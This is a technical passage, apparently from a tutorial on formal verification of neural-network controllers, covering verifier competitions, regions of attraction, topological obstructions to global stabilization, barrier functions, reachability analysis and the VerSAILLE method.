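1. It searches for a counterexample by starting from many states and following the gradient towards a violation. If it finds one, the verdict is "falsified".
2. It bounds the whole box once, without splitting. If the bound is good enough, the verdict is "verified".
3. It splits the box repeatedly, and also searches the smaller boxes for counterexamples. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

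A "falsified" verdict rules out a combination of V, κ and ρ, but the loop may still converge from the counterexample. If the user sets ρ = 0.9 and κ = 0.02 in the running example, the search can find x = 0.93, where F is about +0.004, and return "falsified". The loop does converge from 0.93, and a smaller κ would work at that state.

### Other solvers, and how hard the problem is

Three older families of methods can check the same kinds of condition:

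| Method | What it accepts | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers, such as dReal and Z3 | Logical formulas over real numbers; dReal also takes functions such as sine | Search that makes little use of graphics processors |
| Mixed-integer programming | Piecewise-linear networks and certificates | One yes/no variable for each neuron that can switch |
| Sum-of-squares programming | Polynomials | A matrix that grows steeply with the number of variables and the degree |
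| Bound propagation with branch-and-bound | Any chain of operations with known linear bounds | The number of boxes |

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for a state that violates the condition, and the proof succeeds if the solver shows that none exists. α,β-CROWN has an interface that accepts existing dReal scripts after a one-line change.

Mixed-integer programming describes a ReLU exactly. For an input z between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, it uses a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and requires the output y to satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a). Fifty such neurons allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of values for a, although good solvers rule out most of them without trying each one. V = x² can't be written as a linear constraint, so in the running example a user would switch to V = |x|.

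Sum-of-squares programming can also describe a ReLU with input z and output y exactly, using y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, but each neuron adds a variable. Writing a degree-6 polynomial as a sum of squares takes a matrix with 120 rows for seven variables and 680 rows for fourteen. The sum-of-squares analysis of the Hornet had seven states.

In their tutorial, Li and colleagues expect bound propagation to scale best because it runs in parallel and accepts more kinds of function. They base this on how the methods work and do not compare their running times. They also develop α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses bound propagation.

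No known verification method is fast on every ReLU network, because checking whether a network's output can cross a threshold is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with no known algorithm that is always efficient. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 otherwise. Summing one such neuron per clause gives a network whose output is zero exactly when the whole formula is true. Further neurons can force the inputs to be 0 or 1.

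*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results on a test set built this way, with 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, each with between 2 and 100 variables. Three of the seven tools solved all 100. Two others proved that no solution exists for only 9 of the 50 formulas without one. Tools may therefore still reach a verdict on a given network despite the worst-case hardness, but that hardness means nobody can promise a verdict in advance.

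### Results on a shared stability benchmark

VNN-COMP runs each verification tool on the same problems, under time limits and on hardware of equal cost. One of its benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, tests Lyapunov conditions for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The problem has six state variables and 275 network parameters. Each of its 80 instances is a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, on which a tool has to prove that the conditions hold or find a state that violates them.

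In 2025, α,β-CROWN verified 68 rings and falsified 12, leaving none undecided. It was the only tool with results on the benchmark. The tool's developers had proposed the benchmark and had replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that tools that can't handle sines and cosines could take part. The proofs apply to that network, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

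A second control benchmark, cersyve, tests certificates that a system stays within safe limits, using tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, and the runners-up in the overall ranking, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, solved 10 and 8.

In 2026 the stability benchmark moved to the competition's main track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a total time limit of 0.6 hours for the benchmark's 80 instances, or about 27 seconds each. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances, most of which are unrelated to control. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108.

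The 2026 results also indicate how much splitting contributes. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple had no results. Even so, finding a violation seems to require a much simpler method than proving that there is none.

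For Lyapunov problems, the α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that a new way of discarding parts of boxes cut both the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half. These results are encouraging for problems with six variables and a few hundred parameters, but they do not establish that the approach would work for a walking robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds.

### Training the controller and certificate together

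Verification is easier if the controller and V suit each other and the verifier. Counterexample-guided training works towards this in a loop:

1. Train the controller and V on a set of sample states.
2. Search for states that violate the Lyapunov condition.
3. Add those states to the training set and repeat until the search finds none.
4. Run the verifier over the whole region.

Li and colleagues point out that the loop typically needs a carefully designed starting point and that the resulting networks can be hard to verify. A network may satisfy the condition at every state, but by such a small margin that the bounds stay positive until the boxes are tiny.

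Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective. It divides the region into boxes and computes a bound for each. Boxes that pass add nothing to the loss, and the others add the amount by which they fail. In the table above, the box from 0.75 to 0.9 would add 0.0038 and its neighbour from 0.6 to 0.75 would add nothing. The bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust the weights accordingly. If a box still fails, the algorithm splits it and continues with the halves. The loss can also include counterexamples.

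In one comparison on a quadrotor restricted to two-dimensional motion, by researchers who work on certified training, that method produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training. In both approaches, the verifier provides the final proof.

Training can't extend the stable region beyond what the motor allows. In the running example, training could improve the margin at 0.9 but could never certify a start at 1.

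### Why the certified region is smaller than the true one

Part of the gap comes from the edge of the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts on the boundary never converges, so V can't shrink there at a fixed rate. In the running example, a trajectory that starts at x = 1 stays at that point. Inside the region, V falls more slowly as the state gets closer to the boundary, so any fixed κ excludes a strip of states next to it. Loose bounds and time limits can exclude more states.

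The size of the certified region also depends on the shape of V. For the three-neuron controller from the previous section, the region of attraction is −1 < x < 1/3. Sublevel sets of x² are symmetric about zero, so in continuous time V = x² certifies only |x| < 1/3, which is half of the region's length. If V is instead asymmetric, equal to x² for positive x and x²/9 for negative x, the set V < 1/9 is the entire region.

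A function whose sublevel sets fill the region also exists in much more general cases. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov showed how to characterise it. Choose a function h that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and treat h(x) as a cost per unit of time. Let U(x) be the total cost of the trajectory that starts at x. With a suitable h, this total is finite if the trajectory converges and infinite if it does not. Then W = 1 − e^(−U) is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction, and it satisfies

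∇W(x) · f(x, π(x)) = −h(x)(1 − W(x)), with W(0) = 0.

If h = 2x² for |x| ≤ 1/2 and h = 1/2 for larger |x|, the solution for the two-neuron loop is W = 1 − e^(−x²) for |x| ≤ 1/2 and W = 1 − e^(−1/4)√(2(1 − |x|)) for 1/2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. W is about 0.65 at |x| = 0.9 and 0.89 at |x| = 0.99, and reaches 1 at the edge, where |x| = 1.

For most systems nobody can solve Zubov's equation by hand, so researchers train a network to approximate W. The approximation needs a verifier like any other candidate, but it can still indicate where the boundary of the stable region lies. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* uses this idea to choose training states and expands the training region step by step.

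A small gap between the certified region and the true boundary also leaves out a larger share of the volume when there are more state variables. A certified region that reaches 90 per cent of the way to the true boundary in every direction has about 53 per cent of the true region's volume in six dimensions, and 28 per cent in twelve.

A small certified region is therefore weak evidence that a controller is fragile. The region may be small because of the controller, the certificate or the time limit, and simulation can help identify which. For the two-neuron loop with κ = 0.1, the certificate stops at 0.66, but simulations from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all converge, which suggests that the certificate is the cause. For the three-neuron loop, a simulation from 0.34 diverges, so the controller itself limits the region on that side. Ranking the two Hornet control laws required upper bounds from simulation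 as well as the certified sizes.

A small certified region can also be enough for an application. If no push takes x beyond 0.6, and the state has time to settle between pushes, the certificate that stops at 0.66 covers every case and guarantees that V halves within seven steps.

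## Global stability, and systems that cannot have it

An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and its region of attraction is the whole state space. Engineers then don't have to check whether a push could take the machine outside a certified region. For some machines, the shape of the state space or the strength of the motor can rule out this property, however long the controller trains. An engineer can check for both before training starts.

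### Converging from everywhere is not enough

Global attractivity means convergence from every start, whether or not the equilibrium is stable. Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, give an example with an unstable equilibrium. The state is an angle θ on a circle, so 0 and 2π are the same point, and

dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2).

The rate is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else, so every trajectory moves anticlockwise until it arrives at 0. A state that starts at 0.1 has already passed the equilibrium and has to go almost all the way round. Solving the equation shows that cot(θ/2) falls at a constant rate of 1/2, so the state takes about 40 units of time to reach the far side of the circle and about 80 to come back within 0.1 of the equilibrium. A state that starts closer to 0 on the same side takes longer, but still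 makes almost a full turn. If θ were the joint angle of a robot arm, a light touch could send the resting arm through a complete swing.

Two weaker properties also have "global" in their names. Almost-global asymptotic stability allows some starting states not to converge, as long as those states together have zero volume. For example, the loop dθ/dt = −sin θ on the circle converges to 0 from everywhere except θ = π, a second, unstable equilibrium. No machine starts at exactly π, but one that starts nearby is slow to leave. From a distance δ, the state needs about ln(2/δ) units of time to get halfway back to 0, or 7.6 units for δ = 0.001. Jongeneel and Moulay, in *Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization* (2023), do not consider the property robust, because under even tiny perturbations the set of states to avoid no longer has zero volume.

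Semi-global stability is a property of a family of controllers, and means that the designer can bring any bounded set of starting states into the region of attraction by adjusting the controller. With the plant dx/dt = x³ + u and the controller u = −kx, the region of attraction is |x| < √k. The designer can cover any bounded set by choosing a large enough k, but no single k covers every starting state. A trained network has fixed weights, so its users need to know the region of attraction for those weights.

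| Property | Lyapunov stable? | Starts that converge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global attractivity | Not required | All | dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2) on the circle |
| Global asymptotic stability | Yes | All | dx/dt = −x |
| Almost-global asymptotic stability | Yes | All except a set of zero volume | dθ/dt = −sin θ on the circle |
| Semi-global asymptotic stability | Yes | Any bounded set, after adjusting the controller | dx/dt = x³ − kx |

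### Why V must grow without limit

For a global proof, V must also grow without limit as ‖x‖ does. Control theorists call this condition of Lyapunov's theorem radial unboundedness, and a proof that omits it can be wrong. Take

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁²x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂,

with V = x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + x₂². This V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every state except the origin. But the product w = x₁x₂ obeys dw/dt = w(w − 2), so it grows whenever it starts above 2. From (3, 1), x₁ reaches infinity after about 0.55 units of time. Over the same period V falls from 1.9 to about 1.33.

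V can decrease while the state diverges because the first term of V never exceeds 1, however large x₁ becomes. The sublevel sets of V at levels above 1 extend to infinity in the x₁ direction, so a trajectory can stay inside one and still diverge. Sublevel sets below level 1 are bounded, so V is still a valid local certificate that proves convergence from every state with V < 1.

### The obstruction for anything that rotates

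No continuous closed-loop system dθ/dt = f(θ) on a circle can have a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium. If 0 is asymptotically stable, f must be negative just above 0 and positive just below 2π, so that the state returns from both sides. Since f is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between. That point is another equilibrium, and a trajectory that starts there never reaches 0.

The theorem of Bhat and Bernstein extends this to a much larger class of systems. It states that no continuous closed loop has a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium if the state space is a vector bundle over a compact manifold (without edges and of dimension at least one). It assumes that each starting state has exactly one trajectory, which continues for all time. A manifold is a space that looks like flat space close up, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. It is compact if, roughly,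 it has finite extent and no missing points. A vector bundle attaches a copy of a vector space to each point of the manifold. For a pendulum, the manifold is the circle of angles and the attached space is the line of possible angular velocities, so the state space is a cylinder.

The proof is by contradiction, and the pendulum shows how it works:

1. Suppose that some equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. Start one trajectory from every angle, all at zero speed.
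2. Follow the trajectories and record only their angles. At the start, the angles cover the whole circle. In the limit, they have all reached the equilibrium angle.
3. Replace time t by τ = 1 − e^(−t), which runs from 0 to 1. The recorded angles now describe a continuous shrinking of the circle to one of its own points, without leaving the circle.
4. No such shrinking exists, because a circle cannot contract to a point within itself without tearing. The same is true of every compact manifold of this kind.

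Step 3 uses Lyapunov stability. Once a trajectory is close to the equilibrium, its neighbours are close too, and stability keeps them all there, so the shrinking is continuous up to and including τ = 1. In the sin²(θ/2) example, states just past the equilibrium still move away and make a full turn, so the shrinking is discontinuous at τ = 1 and the theorem does not rule the example out.

The theorem covers pendulums, planar chains of links, spinning tops and spacecraft with reaction wheels. Bhat and Bernstein loosely summarise its scope as every mechanical system with at least one rotational degree of freedom. It also applies to continuous controllers with internal memory, such as recurrent networks, because the memory only adds dimensions to the state space. Jongeneel and Moulay describe a later result that extends the obstruction to continuous time-varying feedback. Sampling the state and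 holding the action between samples does not avoid the obstruction either, because each new state still depends continuously on the last.

Networks built from ReLU, tanh or other continuous activations are continuous functions, so training cannot get round the theorem. What goes wrong depends on how the network receives the angle:

- If it reads sin θ and cos θ, the policy is continuous on the circle. The theorem applies, and some starting states do not converge or the equilibrium is unstable.
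- If it reads θ as a running total that counts full turns, it can choose different actions for the same physical orientation.
- If it reads θ reset to the range from −π to π, its action usually jumps where the range ends. The theorem doesn't apply to the jump, but noise there can cause trouble.

Global claims in this area are therefore worth checking. Bhat and Bernstein found that attitude controllers published in 1968 and 1985 with claims of global asymptotic stability each produced a closed loop with two equilibria.

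### Unwinding, and a controller that avoids it

Bhat and Bernstein use a rigid body rotating about a fixed axis to illustrate the problem of counting turns. The body's moment of inertia is 1, so the torque u equals the angular acceleration. The controller is u = −kθ − cω, where θ is the angle, ω is the angular velocity, and k and c are positive. If θ were a position on a line, the closed loop would be globally asymptotically stable.

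If the body starts at rest with θ = 4π, it already has the desired orientation and needs no torque. But the controller drives θ from 4π to 0, which turns the body through at least two full revolutions before it stops where it began. With k = 1 and c = 2, it passes through the desired orientation after about 1.7 units of time, still turning at 3.9 radians per unit of time. Engineers call this needless rotation unwinding. On a spacecraft, it wastes fuel and can excite vibrations.

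Unwinding also occurs in three dimensions. Spacecraft software often represents orientation by a unit quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to 1. A rotation by an angle φ away from the target has the quaternion (η, ε), where η = cos(φ/2) and ε is the rotation axis multiplied by sin(φ/2). The quaternions (η, ε) and (−η, −ε) describe the same orientation. Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel (2010), in *Quaternion-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Global Attitude Tracking*, compare three feedback laws, first for a body whose angular velocity the controller sets directly:

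- ω = −ε always steers towards η = 1. A body that starts near η = −1 is almost at its target, but it turns through nearly 360 degrees.
- ω = −sgn(η)ε takes the shorter way round. It jumps at η = 0, where the body is 180 degrees from the target and both ways are equally long.
- ω = −hε uses a stored value h, either 1 or −1, to remember which way the body is turning.

The second law converges from every starting state if the measurements are perfect. Mayhew and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small measurement noise can prevent convergence. If the body starts close enough to the 180-degree position, there is a noise signal that keeps it there forever by giving η the wrong sign whenever the body begins to leave. Random noise is unlikely to follow this worst-case pattern for long, but it can still make the controller change direction repeatedly and delay convergence.

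The third law is a hybrid feedback, which combines continuous motion with occasional jumps in a stored value. It changes h only when hη falls to −δ, for a chosen threshold δ between 0 and 1, a delay called hysteresis. With δ = 0.1, the controller keeps turning the same way until the remaining rotation exceeds about 191 degrees, at which point turning the other way is about 23 degrees shorter. After a switch, hη is at least δ and the feedback increases it further, so measurement errors in η smaller than δ cannot cause repeated switching.

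Convergence follows from the function V = 2(1 − hη), which falls continuously between switches and drops by at least 4δ at each switch. However, the body sometimes takes the slightly longer way round. At δ = 0 the law becomes the discontinuous law, and at δ = 1 or above it can no longer switch usefully and unwinding returns.

The fixed-axis body that started at 4π stays still under this feedback, apart from an initial correction of h if the stored value was wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, because h jumps. A learned policy can use the same approach, with a network supplying the continuous part and a simple rule outside it changing h. The proof has to cover the network and the rule together.

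### What a motor of limited strength cannot do

The topological theorem does not apply to the running example, whose state space is a line with no rotation. The example still cannot be globally stabilized, because its motor is too weak to bring back any state above 1. This is true for every policy, including switched policies and policies with memory. For the more general plant dx/dt = ax + u with a > 0 and |u| ≤ M, the recoverable states are those with |x| < M/a, so doubling the motor's strength doubles the recoverable range.

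The same calculation works for one coordinate of a larger system. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-state discrete-time plant whose second state becomes 1.05x₂ + 0.1u at each step, with |u| ≤ 1. At x₂ = 2, the plant adds 0.1 and the strongest action removes 0.1, so x₂ stays at 2. If x₂ starts above 2, it grows even under the strongest action. In general, a linear continuous-time plant with limited actions cannot be made globally stable if any eigenvalue of the plant without control has a positive real part.

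The two obstructions differ in how much of the state space they exclude. A continuous policy for a rotating body may fail only from a set of starting states with zero volume, and adding one stored value and a switching rule can recover those states. A weak motor excludes a whole region, which can be recovered only by changing the machine.

### Proving global stability where it is possible

Splitting a region into boxes, as in the previous section, cannot by itself cover an unbounded state space. The alternative is to find a V and prove algebraically that its inequalities hold everywhere.

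Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, does this for discrete-time plants with polynomial equations. The method uses an exact semialgebraic model of the network, meaning a description made of polynomial equations and inequalities. As the previous section showed, a ReLU has such a description. The procedure is then:

1. Write down the constraints for every neuron at the current step and at the next one, together with the plant equation that links the two steps.
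2. Choose a polynomial V with unknown coefficients. It may depend on the neuron outputs as well as the state, which lets it change shape where neurons switch on or off.
3. Require that V is never negative and falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step. To make the requirement checkable, write each expression that must be non-negative as a sum of squares plus terms that the constraints keep at zero or above.
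4. Search for the coefficients with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues.

If the search succeeds, adding up the decreases in V shows that the sum of ‖x(k)‖² over all steps is at most the starting value of V. The sum is finite, so x(k) converges to 0. Radial unboundedness needs no separate condition, because V cannot go below zero and so must be at least ‖x‖² to fall by that much in one step.

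The two-neuron network is small enough to do this by hand on a plant that it can stabilise globally. Take dx/dt = −x + u in steps of 0.1, so that the next state is 0.9x + 0.1u. Write u = −s, where s is 2x limited to the range from −1 to 1. Since s has the same sign as 2x and is no larger in size, s(2x − s) is never negative. Then

x² − (0.9x − 0.1s)² = 0.19x² + 0.08s² + 0.09s(2x − s).

Every term on the right is zero or positive, so V = x²/0.19 falls by at least x² at every step, from any starting state. On the original plant the next state is 1.1x − 0.1s, and no V can prove global stability because trajectories that start above 1 diverge.

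Korda tested the method on randomly generated linear plants with ReLU networks and a quadratic V. The solver took 59 seconds with 10 states and one layer of 500 neurons, 46 seconds with 50 states and 10 neurons, and 16 seconds with 10 states and 30 layers of 20 neurons. These times exclude problem setup, which took more than two hours for several larger combinations. The program certified every stable system in the test.

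That success rate is less informative about global stability than it looks, because the networks had no bias terms. Doubling the starting state therefore doubles the whole trajectory, so local stability implies global stability. A controller that saturates, like the two-neuron one, lacks this scaling property. Korda presents the experiments as a proof of concept.

Detailleur and colleagues extended the method to more kinds of network. Functions such as tanh have no exact polynomial description, so earlier work enclosed them between bounds, which meant that V had to decrease even along trajectories that the real loop never follows. Detailleur and colleagues instead build the network from similar functions that do have an exact description, such as cx/√(1 + (cx)²) in place of tanh. They also cover recurrent networks.

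Their global example is a 1-kilogram mass on a spring with a nonlinear damper. A controller with two smooth neurons applies a force limited to ±1. The solver found a V of degree 4 that certifies global asymptotic stability. The spring and damper would bring this mass to rest without any control, and the controller's weights come from a standard linear design instead of training. The result shows the method can handle saturation and nonlinear damping, but not that it would work for a large trained policy.

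For the plant with the limit at |x₂| = 2, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons to imitate a slower optimising controller, using 62,500 samples. Since global stability was impossible, they certified stability only within a region. This required a different formulation of the search, because a V that decreases locally may not prove stability. For the unstable loop x(k+1) = 2x(k), they give a positive V that falls at every step near 0 only because it has a peak there. Their algorithm avoids such false certificates by also proving that trajectories never leave the region, and it enlarges the region in stages.

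Both groups solve the programs in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the certificates hold only up to small numerical errors unless someone checks them exactly. Detailleur and colleagues say the main challenge for bigger networks is the computation needed to solve large semidefinite programs.

Korda proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable even for linear discrete-time plants with ReLU networks, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however fast the computer. The proof builds on an earlier result about linear systems with saturation, and expresses each saturation as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, as in the running example. Undecidability means that nobody can compute in advance how high a degree V may need. If the program finds no certificate, the loop may be unstable, or it may be stable with a certificate outside the search.

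### What to specify instead

Where global stability is impossible, a specification should name a region from which the loop must converge and state what must happen outside it. For the running example in steps of 0.1, it could require convergence from every start with |x| ≤ 0.9, with V = x² halving within 35 steps, which the previous section's certificate covers. It could then require a brake to engage if |x| exceeds 0.9. The brake has to be fast because, under the steady outward push of 0.6 considered earlier, x goes from 0.9 to 1 in about 0.18 units of time in the continuous loop.

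For a rotating machine with a continuous policy, the specification can state which starts it excludes instead of saying "almost every start". For example, the loop dθ/dt = −sin θ comes within 0.1 radians of its target in 6.2 units of time from every start at least 5 degrees away from the opposite orientation. For starts closer than that, the specification could require a fixed push in one direction until the machine is 5 degrees away. If the policy switches instead, the specification should state the largest measurement error the policy must tolerate and the largest rotation the machine may make on the way back. It should also treat θ = 0, 2π and 4π as the same target, so that a test started at 4π exposes unwinding.

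## Staying out of danger and completing a task

Stability describes where a closed-loop system ends up, but most machines also have states they must never enter and tasks they must complete. In the table, U is the set of bad states and G is the set of good states.

| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | x(t) ∉ U for all t | The system never enters a bad state |
| Liveness | x(t) ∈ G for some t | The system eventually enters a good state |
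| Reach-avoid | x(t) ∈ G for some t, and x(s) ∉ U for all s ≤ t | The system gets to the goal without entering a bad state on the way |
| Temporal logic (an example) | □(low battery → ◇ at dock) | Whenever the battery is low, the robot later gets to its dock |

The last row uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole trajectories, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The order of the symbols changes the meaning. ◇□(at dock) means that the robot eventually reaches the dock and stays there, while □◇(at a customer's door) means that it keeps returning to customers' doors. The delivery robot that sits on its charging dock meets the first requirement and fails the second. Convergence to an equilibrium also has the ◇□ form, since it requires ◇□(‖x‖ < ε) for every ε > 0.

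A safety violation happens in finite time, so a simulation can expose one. But no finite simulation can show that a robot will never reach its goal, unless the control loop is deterministic and returns to exactly an earlier state. A deadline removes this difficulty, because if the robot must reach its goal within 100 steps, a 100-step simulation shows whether it has failed.

### Checking decisions and checking trajectories

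Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checks on a single decision from checks on a trajectory. A typical single-decision check proves that a robot's policy never outputs "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, even with some noise in the distance readings. Standard network verifiers can do this because it needs no model of the environment. The survey describes such methods as the most mature, and only three methods in its table cover more than one step.

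A policy can pass every check of this kind and still fail, because small errors add up. Suppose a retrained network replaces the two-neuron controller, and the test accepts any action within 0.6 of the original's. With time steps of 0.1, an error of 0.6 shifts the next state by only 0.06. A network whose action is always 0.6 too high for positive x passes the test at every such state. But if x starts at 0, it exceeds 1/2 after 18 steps and 1 after 36, and by then even the original controller could not bring it back.

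A check can also detect danger too late. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second needs a gap of 25 metres to match the other car's speed if its brakes can reduce the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. A collision is therefore already certain. Yet even if the car brakes fully from the start, a test run every tenth of a second that checks only for a collision in the next tenth will pass 27 times in a row.

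A one-step check proves safety if it is applied to the right set. Suppose a set S contains all the starting states and no bad ones, and the next state is in S whenever the current state is. Then the system stays in S forever. For the car, S could be the states in which the gap exceeds the braking distance. The three main ways to prove safety differ in where they get S: a barrier function, a computation of reachable states, or an existing proof about a whole family of controllers.

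### Barrier functions

A barrier function B is a certificate of safety. In continuous time, it is a continuously differentiable function that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every bad state;
- dB/dt = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −αB(x) for some fixed α ≥ 0, at every x in an open region that contains the set B ≤ 0.

With a positive α, the third condition lets B rise while it is negative, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. B never becomes positive along a trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0. This is because the product e^(αt)B changes at the rate e^(αt)(dB/dt + αB), which is never positive, so the product can't rise above its starting value, which is at most zero. The set B ≤ 0 is therefore forward-invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting inside it leaves. In discrete time, the third condition is that B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(g(x)) ≤ 0, where g(x)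 is the next state.

The earlier wall example shows what a barrier function can add. Its equations were dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, with a wall at x₁ = 3. For starts with x₁ = 0, the Lyapunov function x₁² + 30x₂² alone certifies values of x₂ up to about 0.55, because its smallest value on the wall is 9. Checking the direction of motion at the wall raised this to 0.62. Now take

- B = x₁ − 3 where x₂ ≤ 0.3;
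- B = x₁ − 10x₂(1 − ln(x₂/0.3)) where x₂ > 0.3.

Where x₂ is above 0.3, dB/dt is exactly −B. Elsewhere, dB/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, which is at most −x₁ + 3 = −B. So the third condition holds on the whole plane with α = 1. B is at least x₁ − 3, so it is positive beyond the wall. When x₁ = 0, B is at most zero up to x₂ = 0.3e, or about 0.815, which is the true limit. The barrier can match this limit exactly because its set does not have to shrink towards an equilibrium.

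This B came from solving the equations. For larger systems, researchers train a network to serve as B and then verify it. Li and colleagues treat the barrier and Lyapunov conditions as the same kind of problem, since both concern the sign of an expression over a box. Engineers also use barrier functions while a machine is running, to modify or reject actions that would break the third condition. Marzari and colleagues point out that if the barrier is learned, this only moves the verification problem to the barrier.

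### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis starts with a box of states and computes another box that contains every possible next state, then repeats the process. If no box contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers.

The two-neuron loop in steps of 0.1 shows what can go wrong. The next state is 1.1x + 0.1u, and the starting box is 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.4. Plain interval arithmetic handles x and u separately:

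1. In the first step, u is between −0.8 and −0.4. So 1.1x is between 0.22 and 0.44, 0.1u is between −0.08 and −0.04, and the next state is between 0.14 and 0.40.
2. In the second step, x is between 0.14 and 0.40 and u is between −0.8 and −0.28, which puts the next state between 0.074 and 0.412.

The real next state is 0.9x, so the true range gets narrower while the computed one gets wider.

| Step | True range | Computed range |
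|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 to 0.400 | 0.200 to 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.180 to 0.360 | 0.140 to 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.162 to 0.324 | 0.074 to 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.118 to 0.236 | −0.194 to 0.548 |
| 9 | 0.077 to 0.155 | −0.748 to 1.128 |

By step 9 the computed range includes states above 1, from which the loop diverges, although every real trajectory is close to 0. The linear bounds described earlier avoid the problem here.

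A second source of error remains, which comes from the boxes themselves. For example, the system dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ circles the origin, turning by 45 degrees every π/4 units of time. If the initial set is an upright square that extends 1 from the origin in each direction, the smallest upright box around it after one such step extends 1.41. After another step the computed box extends 2, while the true set is the original square again. After eight steps the box is 16 times too wide. Analysing several steps together, splitting boxes or using other shapes all help, but they require more computation.

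Reachability can also prove safety for all time if the computed sets stop spreading. In the two-neuron loop, the states reachable in one step from the box from −0.4 to 0.4 fill the range from −0.36 to 0.36. This range lies inside the starting box, so a single step proves that the state never leaves the box. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range as −0.52 to 0.52, which extends outside the box, so it can't prove this.

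### Carrying over a proof from control theory

Engineers have already proved some control strategies safe without any network in the loop. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse such proofs with a method called VerSAILLE. It begins with a control envelope, which is a rule that says which actions are permitted in each state and leaves the choice among them open. Cruise control illustrates the idea. Let p be the gap to the car in front, c the closing speed and b the strongest braking, and suppose the controller decides every T seconds. A simple envelope always permits full braking. It permits raising the closing speed at a rate a only if the gap will still exceed the braking distance at the next decision:

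p − cT − aT²/2 > (c + aT)²/(2b).

With b = 2, c = 10 and T = 0.1, the car may hold its speed (a = 0) only if the gap is more than 26 metres. VerSAILLE then works in four steps:

1. Someone proves, in a formal logic for programs that interact with differential equations, that every controller inside the envelope keeps the system safe forever. The proof supplies an invariant, which here says that the gap exceeds the braking distance.
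2. A tool turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted actions.
3. A network verifier checks that the network's action satisfies the formula at every state in the invariant.
4. If it does, everything the network can do was already covered by the original proof, so the safety guarantee applies to the network with no limit on time.

The third step involves only the network's inputs and outputs, but the property it checks comes from a proof about the closed loop.

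The formula contains terms such as c², but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues replace the curves with straight-line approximations. If the verifier then reports a violation, they find the surrounding region where the ReLU network is exactly linear and check the original formula there. They also group conditions that share the same inputs. In their aircraft study, naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion separate queries, and grouping cut this to about 19,000.

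That study covers a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system uses a separate network for each possible previous piece of advice, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. For an intruder in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved that two of the eight networks, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", were safe. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations. In one example, the advice changes from climb to descend, causing a near-collision six seconds later.

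The safe verdicts do not cover the advice "clear of conflict", and when the intruder climbs or descends, even those two networks have counterexamples. For cruise control, the tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to either prove safety or list all the violations. In a third case, an airship controller performed very well on average in simulated wind, but verification showed that unlikely gusts could make it fail from large parts of its input space.

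VerSAILLE depends on having an envelope, and many machines have none. An envelope that is stricter than necessary can also reject a safe network.

### Certificates for finishing a task

A robot that never moves may be perfectly safe. To prove that a system also completes its task, a single function can combine the roles of a barrier and a Lyapunov function. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a function V in discrete time, with constants α > β and ε > 0, such that

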